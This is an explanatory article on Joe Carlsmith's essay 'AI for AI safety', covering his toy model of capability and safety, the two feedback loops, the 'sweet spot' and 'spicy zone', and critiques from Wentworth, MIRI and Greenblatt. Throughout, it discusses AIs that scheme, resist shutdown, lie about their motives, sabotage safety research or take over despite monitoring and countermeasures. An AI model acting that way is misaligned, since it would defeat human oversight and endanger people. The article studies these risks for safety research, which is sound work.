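# Joe Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety": the sweet spot, the spicy zone and the two feedback loops

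## The essay and the model behind it

"AI for AI safety" is an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on using AI systems to reduce the dangers of more powerful AI systems. Carlsmith published it on 14 March 2025, as text and as a recording on his podcast, *Joe Carlsmith Audio*. It is the fourth essay in his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", which now has at least ten. His central claim is that people should try very hard to use AI labor, the cognitive work that AIs do, to make AI safe, because developers will use a great deal of it to make AI more capable anyway.

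Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*. From 2019 he worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote long reports on power-seeking AI and on scheming, in which an AI covertly works against its developers to gain power. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to help design the document that sets out Claude's intended character. According to his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the company signs off on what he publishes about his work there, but he otherwise writes freely and speaks only for himself. The move is relevant because an argument for giving safety work to frontier AIs suits the companies that build them. However, the essay predates the job by eight months, and Carlsmith lists salary and equity among the things that could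 distort his views.

### The toy model

The series is about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that is far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. In the first essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or escaping from its operating environment. Power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals might all have reason to seek power in these ways. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue AIs have become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. A government that voluntarily hands power to AIs has not lost control in this sense, although it has made later rogue behavior easier. The alignment problem is how to get the benefits of superintelligence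 without losing control.

How likely is success? In the third essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith separates what nature decides from what people decide. Nature sets how hard the technical problem is, for instance how readily ordinary training produces scheming AIs. People's competence determines which versions of the problem they would survive. Written as a formula,

P(no loss of control) = Σ P(version *v* is the real one) × P(no loss of control, given *v*),

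where the sum runs over every version *v* of the problem that might turn out to be real. Only the second factor is open to human effort. Carlsmith wants to raise it wherever effort gains the most, and he complains that many approaches to alignment amount to a plan to die if the problem is hard.

Carlsmith uses a toy model to explain what competence consists of. It places the power of AI systems, including the access people give them, on a single scale. A developer's capability frontier, *C*, is the level of the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range runs up to *S*, the level of the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. Under the model, *C* must never exceed *S*. For example, using invented numbers, a developer with systems at level 5 and a safety range up to 7 can climb two levels before it has to stop and learn how to make more powerful systems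 safe. If superintelligence begins at level 20, nobody should build it until *S* has reached 20. Safety comes in degrees, so the value of *S* depends on how much risk one tolerates, but Carlsmith thinks the model works for any fixed standard.

Carlsmith describes three "security factors" that help in keeping to the rule. Safety progress raises *S*. Capability restraint holds *C* back when the next step would be unsafe. Risk evaluation determines where *S* and *C* are and where the next training run would put them. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave partly covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

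In the second essay, "When should we worry about AI power-seeking?", Carlsmith distinguishes two main forms of safety progress. Motivation control means shaping what an AI wants. Option control means shaping what it is able to do, for example by monitoring it closely or making the outside world harder to hack. He compares this to preventing crime. Whether an employee tries to steal by hacking her company's payment system depends on her chance of success and what happens if she fails, but also on how content she is with her job and whether she thinks stealing is wrong. Societies both make theft difficult and teach children not to steal. Carlsmith thinks writers on alignment have spent too much time on the extremes (an AI that could be trusted with any amount of power, or restrictions that would contain an AI with any motives) and too little on combining the two kinds of control.

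### What counts as AI for AI safety

To count as AI for AI safety, a strategy must make central use of future AI labor to improve civilization's competence at the alignment problem, and it must not assume that humans first have to make radical progress on alignment by their own labor. The word "radical" leaves plenty of room for ordinary human research. The definition excludes plans in which AIs stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have largely solved the problem.

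AI for AI safety covers a broad range of uses, and Carlsmith gives examples for each security factor. For safety progress, the main one is automated alignment research, in which AIs would propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results. By early 2025 AIs were already doing parts of this, such as checking other models' written reasoning for signs of gaming a task instead of doing it. Cybersecurity is another example. If AIs could prove mathematically that enough of the world's software is secure, a rogue AI would have trouble copying itself out of a lab or breaking into other people's computers.

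For risk evaluation, Carlsmith singles out forecasting, because forecasts can be scored against what happens, and the scores can be used both to train an AI forecaster and to judge how far to trust it. For capability restraint, AIs could help design chips that report how their owners use them, or inspections that confirm a rival is keeping to an agreement without exposing its secrets. In the third essay, Carlsmith cautions that better verification technology may not help much if the main obstacle to a pause is a lack of political will.

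One reader objected in the comments that nearly all the ways Carlsmith lists for AIs to help with alignment are forms of option control, even though Carlsmith doubts that option control alone can restrain a superintelligence. The objection seems roughly right for the measures that harden the outside world. The approach therefore depends heavily on automated alignment research, the item on the list most likely to improve control of motives, and on whether people can check that research. Carlsmith calls automated alignment research the most important application.

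### Three neighboring ideas

The sharpest contrast is with people who think human labor has to come first. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues (2024), who say that plans to align AI with the help of AI contain an "ordering error", since the AIs must be aligned before people can use them safely. A more demanding version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of its leading figures, did not think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers, and then have the smarter humans do the work. Others at MIRI had more hope for present-day research. Enhancement would take a long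 time, so the plan needs a long halt to frontier AI development. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority.

Carlsmith's answer is mostly about the burden of proof. He expects a sustained global pause to be very hard to achieve, he is fairly optimistic about automated alignment research, and he thinks it would be foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it. He also doubts that enhanced humans would be as safe as their advocates assume. In a footnote to the third essay, he argues that people are comfortable with human motives largely because society limits what any one person can do, and that an enhanced human with a real chance of taking over the world would be outside those limits. His argument about enhanced humans seems strong, but the burden-of-proof argument works only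 if a failed attempt leaves room for another. If the attempt could itself be the catastrophe, Soares and Yudkowsky can fairly ask Carlsmith to bear the burden of proof, and the dispute is then about whether AIs can be useful for alignment before they are dangerous.

Carlsmith's proposal resembles "d/acc", the program of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum. The program began with his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The letters stand for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the idea is to build technologies that favor defense over attack, without giving more power to central authorities. His examples include open-source vaccines, clean indoor air and prediction markets. Carlsmith applies the same principle to one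 problem, alignment, and to one source of labor, AI. This narrower aim makes a feedback loop easier to see than in an example like clean air, because AI labor that improves safety gives people safe access to better AI labor.

The two positions have moved closer on restraint. The criticism of his original essay that Buterin found most compelling was that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, speeding up defense will not be enough and somebody must also slow down the dangerous part. He responded by supporting legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In Carlsmith's terms, this is capability restraint. Buterin and Carlsmith still weigh centralization differently. Buterin builds opposition to it into the definition of d/acc. In the tenth essay, *On restraining AI development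 for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats concentrated power as one of the most worrying downsides of international restraint but still supports preparing for restraint.

A "pivotal act" is a single drastic action, carried out with a powerful AI, that transforms the safety situation. Carlsmith also relies on advanced AI but dislikes this frame, partly because it presupposes that the world is doomed by default. He mainly objects that the security factors can improve through a very large number of modest actions by many people and AIs, which he jokingly calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". The difference matters in practice because an AI able to save the world with a single action would presumably also be well placed to wreck it.

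### Wentworth's criticism

The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented under Carlsmith's essay that it had annoyed him. He thought Carlsmith had mapped the debate about AI for AI safety well, but that the patterns in a debate mostly reflect social dynamics and are only loosely connected to how future AIs will behave. His main example was the essay's closing list of core objections: that people will be unable to evaluate the AIs' safety work, that AIs will sabotage it, and that AIs able to help will already be dangerous. Wentworth pointed out that Carlsmith presents these as objections people make, rather than starting from the question of how the plan might fail.

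Carlsmith conceded that he might be relying too heavily on the existing debate, and that it is generally better to list failure modes. He then asked what the list was missing. Wentworth's two follow-up comments do not name a missing failure. The criticism does not refute any item on the list, but it does undermine confidence that the list is complete, because agreement among debaters on the main worries is weak evidence that AIs will go wrong only in those ways.

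Wentworth also went through the toy model piece by piece. He accepted the single scale of capability as a reasonable simplification, and he accepted separating risk evaluation from the other two factors, since people routinely separate finding out from acting. He was more troubled by the safety range, because *S* could mean either the level a company could handle if it did everything right or the level it can handle given how its staff really coordinate. He thinks no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. Suppose the frontier is at 5, a flawless version of the company could manage 7, and the real company can manage 4. The company is then inside its safety range on the first reading but outside it on the second. Carlsmith replied that a footnote to the third essay already mentions this gap and that he had chosen simplicity. The footnote doesn't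 resolve the problem, which seems to be the most damaging of Wentworth's points. The realistic reading is the one that matters for loss of control, so risk evaluation has to examine the company as well as its models.

Wentworth also objected that every developer has its own two lines, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith could fairly answer that he covers this in the third essay, where he says that one cautious developer does not make the others cautious, and lists shared research, common testing practices and enforcement among the things that move everyone's lines. Still, his diagrams show a single actor, which makes it easy to forget that *C* must stay below *S* for every developer at once, a much stricter condition than the one for a single company. A leading lab that widens its own safety range but keeps its methods to itself does little about the least careful lab.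 Wentworth also asked who would do the risk evaluation and why decision-makers would listen. Carlsmith said he had left that open on purpose.

Wentworth's last point was that the two lines are not independent, so one might as well describe the situation by their average and their difference. Carlsmith agreed that they are dependent but found his own version more natural, because risk grows as the frontier advances and safety has to keep up. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, since either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, but the dependence matters when deciding which research to fund. A project that raises *S* by one level and *C* by two leaves its developer worse off, even if it is called safety research, so a funder needs to estimate the project's effect on the gap between the lines. Carlsmith acknowledges this risk in a footnote to the fourth essay, calling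 it "capabilities externalities".

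## The capabilities feedback loop and the safety feedback loop

The gap between a developer's frontier and its safety range will change as AIs take over more of the research that extends each. Carlsmith describes this process as two feedback loops, a framing he thinks he first heard from the researcher Carl Shulman.

In the capabilities feedback loop, AIs help human researchers make AI more capable, for example by writing training code and designing experiments. This extra labor moves the frontier *C* forward faster. The developer then uses the new AIs to help build the next generation, and because they are better researchers than the old ones, the frontier moves faster still. In the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion", capabilities grow so fast that *C* soon leaves the safety range. Carlsmith finds these scenarios the scariest, although he notes that human researchers could also build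 AIs that disempower humanity without much help from AI.

The safety feedback loop starts with AIs that the developer can already use safely. The developer uses some of these AIs' labor to improve the security factors, for example through alignment research or risk forecasts. As those factors improve, the developer can safely build and use more capable AIs, which do better safety work.

The safety loop can fail in more ways than the capabilities loop, because the new AIs have to be safe to use and somebody has to assign them to safety work. The capabilities loop needs only better AIs and a company that wants to go faster. The safety loop also depends on the capabilities loop for better AIs. If a developer raises its safety range from 7 to 9 while its best system stays at 5, it has a wider safety margin, but its AIs are no better at research.

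### The argument for using AI labor

Carlsmith's main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI labor will greatly speed up capabilities research.
2. Safety research that still depends mainly on human labor will not keep pace.
3. Restraint long enough to make up the difference, such as a sustained global pause, is very hard to achieve.
4. So safety research needs AI labor too.

Carlsmith limits the argument to harder versions of the alignment problem, since slow safety research may do little harm if ordinary training happens to produce AIs that don't seek power. He also assumes that the world won't restrain AI development enough to give human researchers time to catch up.

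The conclusion that safety needs AI labor leaves open whether that labor will be enough. Somebody could accept all three premises and infer that humanity is in trouble. Carlsmith grants that automated alignment research may not be viable, and that avoiding disaster would then take a great deal of sustained restraint. He and MIRI therefore diverge at the third premise. MIRI can agree that human safety research would lose a race against automated capabilities research, and conclude that the race has to stop.

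If the safety loop works, it can outpace the capabilities loop by raising *S* so quickly that *C* never catches up, or restrain it by improving risk evaluation and capability restraint enough that developers hold *C* back when they need to. Carlsmith expects some combination of the two.

### A worked illustration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's safety range is 10 units above its frontier, that the frontier rises by 5 units a month and that the safety range rises by 2. The margin then shrinks by 3 units a month, and the lines cross after

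10 ÷ (5 − 2) ≈ 3.3 months.

To outpace the frontier, the developer would have to raise the safety range by at least 5 units a month. If it slows the frontier instead, the result depends heavily on what happens to safety research in the meantime.

| Illustrative case | Frontier, units a month | Safety range, units a month | Months until the lines cross | Rise in the safety range by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
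| No restraint | 5 | 2 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Frontier slowed, safety unaffected | 2.5 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Frontier slowed, safety slows a little | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Both halved | 2.5 | 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Halving the frontier's speed gives the developer 20 months if safety research carries on as before. But Carlsmith notes in a footnote that heavy restraint also deprives the safety loop of more capable AIs, so the feedback in that loop stalls too. If the safety range then rises by only 1.5 units a month, the developer gets only 10 months.

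Of the three cases with restraint, the last gains the least time. When both lines slow in the same proportion, they cross later but at the same level, so the developer reaches the crossing with no more safety progress than if it had never slowed down. The delay could still be valuable, for instance because governments have longer to prepare. To do more than delay the crossing, restraint has to change the ratio between the two speeds. Constant speeds are a simplification, since feedback loops make speeds change. Restraint can also leave a backlog. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that under one proposed cap, companies could keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then catch up quickly once the cap was gone.

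### How fast is the capabilities loop turning?

When Carlsmith published the essay in March 2025, his first premise was largely a forecast. There is now much more evidence about it, although some of the most striking numbers are weaker evidence about AI labor than they seem.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

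log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(token *i*, given the tokens before it),

where the sum runs over all *N* tokens of the test text. A perfect predictor would score zero. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in a similar avalanche as soon as 2027.

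Two days later, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis covers 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

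This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI systems doing research caused the speed-up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the fall in loss should slow down again once the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop should keep it steep or make it steeper.

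The sevenfold figure also depends on a slow starting rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A sevenfold acceleration in pretraining therefore does not mean that AI progress as a whole accelerated sevenfold. Two broader measures of capability, known as ECI and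 MCI, show no matching break, and METR researchers have tentatively suggested as an explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

People also disagree about why Anthropic's progress has sped up. METR estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are growing at 1.9 times the historical trend, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Many people credit coding agents. But nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to explain the change. Reasoning models may also explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed a year later.

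Measurements of the AIs' own research bear more directly on the premise. The *TasteVal* benchmark (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests "experimental research taste", or how well a researcher chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. The model under test directs the research on one of eight open-ended AI research problems, and a fixed coding agent runs the experiments so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that matches the best human expert's result with half as much experimental compute gets a 2.

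Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best of the experts on each task, at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but excludes parity. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before then. When Jaffe and Sherburn instead compared the final quality of the results, they found no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be true because late in a project, when improvements come slowly, a slightly better result may correspond to a large reduction in the computing power needed. That reduction probably matters more to the capabilities loop than final quality does, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run.

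Other figures point in the same direction. According to OpenAI's account in Huxiu, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents complete unaided rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Merging more code doesn't necessarily mean doing more research, but Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, argues that on standard economic assumptions the figure implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher gets done. The first premise therefore seems right about the direction of the effect, and it probably holds now as well as in the future. It is harder to tell whether the loop can sustain itself, because that requires each round of AI progress to speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

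### Does a safety loop exist?

A MIRI staff member disputed Carlsmith's picture in an online debate, speaking personally and describing their own views as the most unusual at MIRI. They denied that safety has a feedback loop in the sense that capabilities obviously does. They saw no reason to think that AIs would help safety research more than capabilities research, or that safety has much less work left to do, and they thought commercial incentives favored capabilities. On this view, each advance in AI widens the gap between capabilities and safety, and a halt is the most likely way to narrow it.

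Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied with an estimate. He imagined a company whose AIs outperform top human experts at AI research, including safety research, and are almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants. The AIs run at 50 times human speed and supply 3 million labor-years of work a year, and the company devotes 20 percent of its resources to alignment. He calculated that in two months, alignment research would get the equivalent of about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts, and in six months it would get 25 years.

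The calculation is right to within rounding. At 50 times human speed, one AI does 8.3 years of work in two months. Supplying 3 million labor-years a year at that speed takes 60,000 AIs. The 3 million already includes the speed, so multiplying by 50 again would count it twice. A fifth of the AIs is 12,000, which Greenblatt rounds down to 10,000. Without that rounding, the total is 100,000 person-years. He holds the AIs' ability fixed, although in practice it would rise during those months. He also notes that there would be little computing power for experiments per person-year, so theoretical work would benefit most.

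Greenblatt's calculation shows that a safety loop could produce an enormous amount of research, but not that the company would learn to make superintelligence safe before building it. In the same two months, the other 80 percent of resources would give capabilities research 400,000 person-years. If making superintelligence safe takes as much work as building it, the company will build it long before it knows how to make it safe. If safety takes less work, or if the AIs advise the company to slow down and use its lead to work on alignment, as Greenblatt thinks they might, the 100,000 person-years of safety research could be plenty. The two of them disagree about how much work safety requires, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

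The calculation also assumes AIs that are already aligned well enough to try hard at conceptual work that people can't easily check. The MIRI staff member objected that this came close to begging the question. Greenblatt agreed that developers could fail to reach this level of alignment. He put the chance that AIs of this ability would scheme by default at about 40 percent, and said he would be pretty skeptical of anybody who put the risk of the whole approach below 3 percent. His argument is best read as a conditional claim that if people can align AIs roughly as capable as human experts, those AIs can probably do much of the remaining work. The hardest part of the problem would then come before superintelligence.

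A commenter on Carlsmith's work raised a different objection, that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. The commenter was apparently Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about alignment. Progress in capabilities ultimately shows up in things that are easy to measure, such as revenue from AI or, later, the production of chips and electricity, whereas people have to rely on their own fallible judgment to assess alignment. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, while a failure of alignment may be final. If the two kinds of research inherently differ in these ways, no amount of effort on automating alignment will remove the difference. The people who worry least will then push ahead fastest, and the commenter concluded that society would need laws or social pressure to slow them down.

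Carlsmith said he basically agreed. He thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, he worries about the least cautious developers, and he expects laws and norms to play an important role. His main argument still holds despite this large concession, because safety research would need AI labor even more. But the safety loop becomes less likely to outpace the capabilities loop, so more depends on restraint, which is hard to get according to his own third premise.

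### Practical obstacles

Even if a safety loop is possible in principle, it could start too late. In one version of this problem, which Carlsmith calls uneven capability arrival, AIs might learn to automate capabilities research well before they can do useful safety research. The best available comparison is between TasteVal and a benchmark in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asks models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were well apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time, and other researchers an estimated 77 percent.

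In August 2026 the best model was mediocre at judging safety proposals, and in October a different one was beating experts at AI research experiments. The comparison is loose, since a result on 92 pairs is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the two benchmarks test different skills. In TasteVal a model gets feedback from its experiments on a problem somebody else has chosen, while in TASTE it has to judge work nobody has done yet. Choosing what to work on is hard to check in capabilities research too, as one of the benchmark's creators acknowledged in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*. How well models do therefore seems to depend on how easy the work is to check, rather than on whether it is safety or capabilities research. That would still put safety at a disadvantage, to the extent that more of its important work is hard to check.

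A second worry is that there will be too little time between when AIs become useful for safety and when the capabilities loop leads to catastrophe. Greenblatt found it plausible that people would have at least six months to a year with AIs that are very helpful for safety work, if people can get them to do it well. By his estimates, that would allow a huge amount of thinking. But faster thinking doesn't speed up all research. A two-month training run still takes two months, and people may need more time after that to check the results and decide what to do about them.

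Carlsmith's third worry is that companies will not invest enough. Greenblatt assumes 20 percent, which would give alignment research 100,000 person-years in two months, compared with 10,000 at 2 percent. A company would be making this choice just when its AIs were most valuable for other work. Underinvestment seems the easiest of the three obstacles to fix, because fixing it needs no scientific discovery, but a company that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind them.

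Carlsmith mentions two further risks more briefly. One is capabilities externalities, and benchmarks like TASTE are an example. In the LessWrong discussion, the same creator warned that a large collection of benchmarks for hard-to-check work would help developers find training methods that improve research taste in general, including for capabilities. The other risk is premature effort. If AIs become twice as efficient at experiments every three months, a safety project that starts today may use twice the computing power it would need if it started three months later. That is a reason to postpone large, expensive projects that AIs will soon do better. It makes less sense to postpone working out how to check the AIs' results, because people will need to know how before they can rely on any of the work.

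## The sweet spot and the spicy zone

The best time to put AIs to work on safety would be when they are already very good at it but cannot yet take over. Carlsmith calls this stage the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". It has two conditions:

1. Frontier AIs are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, provided people can elicit the work, meaning get the AIs to do it at full quality.
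2. Disempowering humanity is not an option for these AIs, given the countermeasures in place.

Countermeasures are human efforts, such as monitoring and stronger cybersecurity, to deny AIs any workable way of taking over. In a footnote, Carlsmith explains that an AI lacks the option of taking over if its attempts would have only a trivial chance of success. The second condition concerns ability, so even an AI with terrible motives can meet it.

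Let *U* be the level of capability at which AIs become radically useful for safety, and *D* the level at which they could disempower humanity. A developer whose capability frontier is *C* is in the sweet spot when

*U* ≤ *C* < *D*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *U* is 10, *D* is 14 and the frontier rises by 2 units a month. The developer then has two months in the sweet spot. Countermeasures that raise *D* to 18 would give it four months, as would halving the frontier's speed, and doing both would give it eight.

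AIs can help raise *D*, for example by finding and fixing security flaws. *U* may also differ between security factors. Carlsmith suggests that AIs might be able to help with coordination before they can help much with alignment research, in which case the sweet spot for coordination would start earlier.

### The five steps

Carlsmith outlines a strategy built around the sweet spot:

1. Reach the sweet spot or create it, which may take heavy investment in countermeasures.
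2. Stay there as long as possible, which may take a lot of capability restraint.
3. Elicit the AIs' abilities that are useful for safety.
4. Do a great deal of AI for AI safety, which requires companies and governments to pay for it.
5. Hope that things are a lot better afterwards.

Carlsmith associates this kind of strategy with Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood, though he isn't sure they would endorse his framing. The fifth step is a hoped-for result of the other four. A developer that spends a year in the sweet spot without learning how to make more powerful AIs safe has only delayed the problem.

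Waiting in the sweet spot is not safe either. AIs at that stage are closer to being able to take over than earlier AIs were, and perhaps only the countermeasures stop them. They are also likely to be capable enough to drive rapid capabilities progress if someone assigns them to that instead of safety work.

### When to use restraint

Carlsmith argues that if people can hold AI development back for only a limited time, there is a case for doing so in the sweet spot. Pausing earlier would leave most of the safety work to humans, while pausing later would mean working with AIs that could already take over.

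Suppose the world can manage 12 months of restraint in total, and safety research advances by 1 unit a month before the sweet spot and 10 units a month inside it. Using all 12 months early gains 12 units, while using them all in the sweet spot gains 120. Using three months early and nine in the sweet spot gains 93, so the early restraint is worthwhile only if it makes at least 2.7 more months of restraint possible in the sweet spot.

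Early restraint might use up some of the budget for restraint later, but Carlsmith points out that this budget may not be fixed, because early restraint gives people practice at coordinating, sets up infrastructure and changes which policies seem possible. He also says we should be skeptical of anyone who races to the brink while promising to stop at the last moment, since they may not stop in time and the race will have built up momentum. He concludes that there is no conclusive argument for saving restraint for the sweet spot.

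The counterpoints seem stronger than the arithmetic. The example assumes 12 months of restraint, but a world that has never practiced restraint might manage almost none when it is needed. Building the means to slow down is also different from slowing down, so governments can develop inspections and chip monitoring now without using up anyone's willingness to pause.

Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" in his tenth essay, from March 2026, and considers the case for it quite strong. He prefers restraint at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next step once developers meet the safety standard, and warns against thinking mainly of a single pause after which the race resumes. The key goal is time for alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AIs, so the rules have to leave researchers enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable models.

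How long could such restraint last? Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could control computing power well enough to hold off the most dangerous AIs for at least a few years. Better algorithms are the main difficulty, because they are much harder to police than data centers. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. If the leader stops, a secret project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power catches up in

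8 × log₂(1/*f*) months.

That is about 27 months for a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power and 53 months for one with a hundredth. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by limiting experiments, but AI researchers might speed it up. Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades, but he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment anyway.

Delay also has a downside, because people die and other catastrophes can happen while the world waits for the benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75 percent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 percent. On these figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve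 for some years, though perhaps not for decades. However, he notes that AI may make biological catastrophe more likely as it spreads dangerous abilities, which is a reason to pause earlier rather than wait for the sweet spot.

In the fourth essay, Carlsmith says that AI for AI safety could backfire politically by giving companies cover to push ahead with dangerous AI and by distracting people from restraint. The first worry is hard to dismiss because a company at almost any level of capability can say it is on its way to the sweet spot. Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to give up technical work for it.

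### The spicy zone

Carlsmith calls the region beyond *D* the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people are relying on them to choose not to. Developers can still use AI for AI safety there, but only if they have made enough progress on motivation control that people have good reason to trust the AIs' motives. In the toy model, the safety range *S* can then extend past *D*.

Carlsmith expects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will eventually have to enter this zone, because he doubts that option control alone can restrain them. Blocking superhuman strategies, for example, would require superhuman monitoring. He doesn't think this is totally obvious, and he points out that nobody has to build superintelligent agents.

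The spicy zone becomes more dangerous as AIs gain more ways to take over, as each way becomes easier, and as fewer AIs have to cooperate. An AI's scruples are less likely to rule out all of its options when it has many, and even a mild desire for power can make an attempt worthwhile if the odds are good enough. An AI that would need thousands of accomplices for a slim chance of success is therefore much less worrying than one that could easily take over alone. Carlsmith complains that arguments about AI risk too often focus on the most extreme case.

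A reader, apparently the LessWrong user kave, objected that most of Carlsmith's examples are forms of option control. Another commenter credits kave with some of the comment's wording. The objection matters because option control can raise *D* and keep people in the sweet spot longer, but it does much less to prepare them for leaving, which depends on shaping motives. The commenter guessed that AIs in a substantial sweet spot could produce a theory of how AI minds work, but was unsure whether people could tell if it was subtly wrong.

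### Would useful AIs already be dangerous?

"Dangerous rogue options" is Carlsmith's name for the objection that AIs able to help with safety could also disempower humanity. If the objection is right, plans to use AI labor to align AI contain the "ordering error" that Leahy and colleagues describe. Leahy and colleagues also complain that alignment "gets implicitly solved" at some point in such plans, with no explanation of how beyond the expectation that unaligned AIs will help.

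A critic on LessWrong raised the objection to Greenblatt's thought experiment about a company whose AIs outperform top human experts. The critic argued that the AIs' skill, speed and numbers might already be enough to take over the world. The critic also expected the AIs to notice that their goals differed from their developers'. Instructions always contain conflicts and ambiguities, so a capable AI has to be good at weighing competing aims, and it could apply the same skill to its own. These AIs would also spend subjective years studying AI motives. The critic thought that an AI smart enough to solve alignment but too weak to rebel was an unstable combination at best, and that leading companies would go straight past it.

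Greenblatt replied that he was not proposing to fully automate safety research with AIs too weak to take over. Handing all the work to an AI would, almost by definition, give it the chance to take over. He expects people to get a lot of useful work, short of full automation, from weaker, controlled AIs. That work, along with plenty of human effort, would help align the first AIs good enough to run the research themselves.

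He thinks these AIs would have to avoid scheming and really try to do what people intend, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check, but would not have to share human values completely. Greenblatt expects this to be much easier than aligning a wildly superhuman AI.

In Carlsmith's terms, Greenblatt's controlled AIs are in the sweet spot, and the AIs that take over the research are at the milder end of the spicy zone. The objection is therefore much stronger against a plan to finish the job in the sweet spot than against a plan to make the next step safer. Greenblatt and the critic still disagree about whether partial alignment helps. The critic thinks it provides basically no protection until people have very nearly solved the problem. Greenblatt seems more likely to be right about AIs only slightly better than human experts, because modest scruples can be enough when the routes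 to power are few and unpromising, but partial alignment helps less with each more capable generation.

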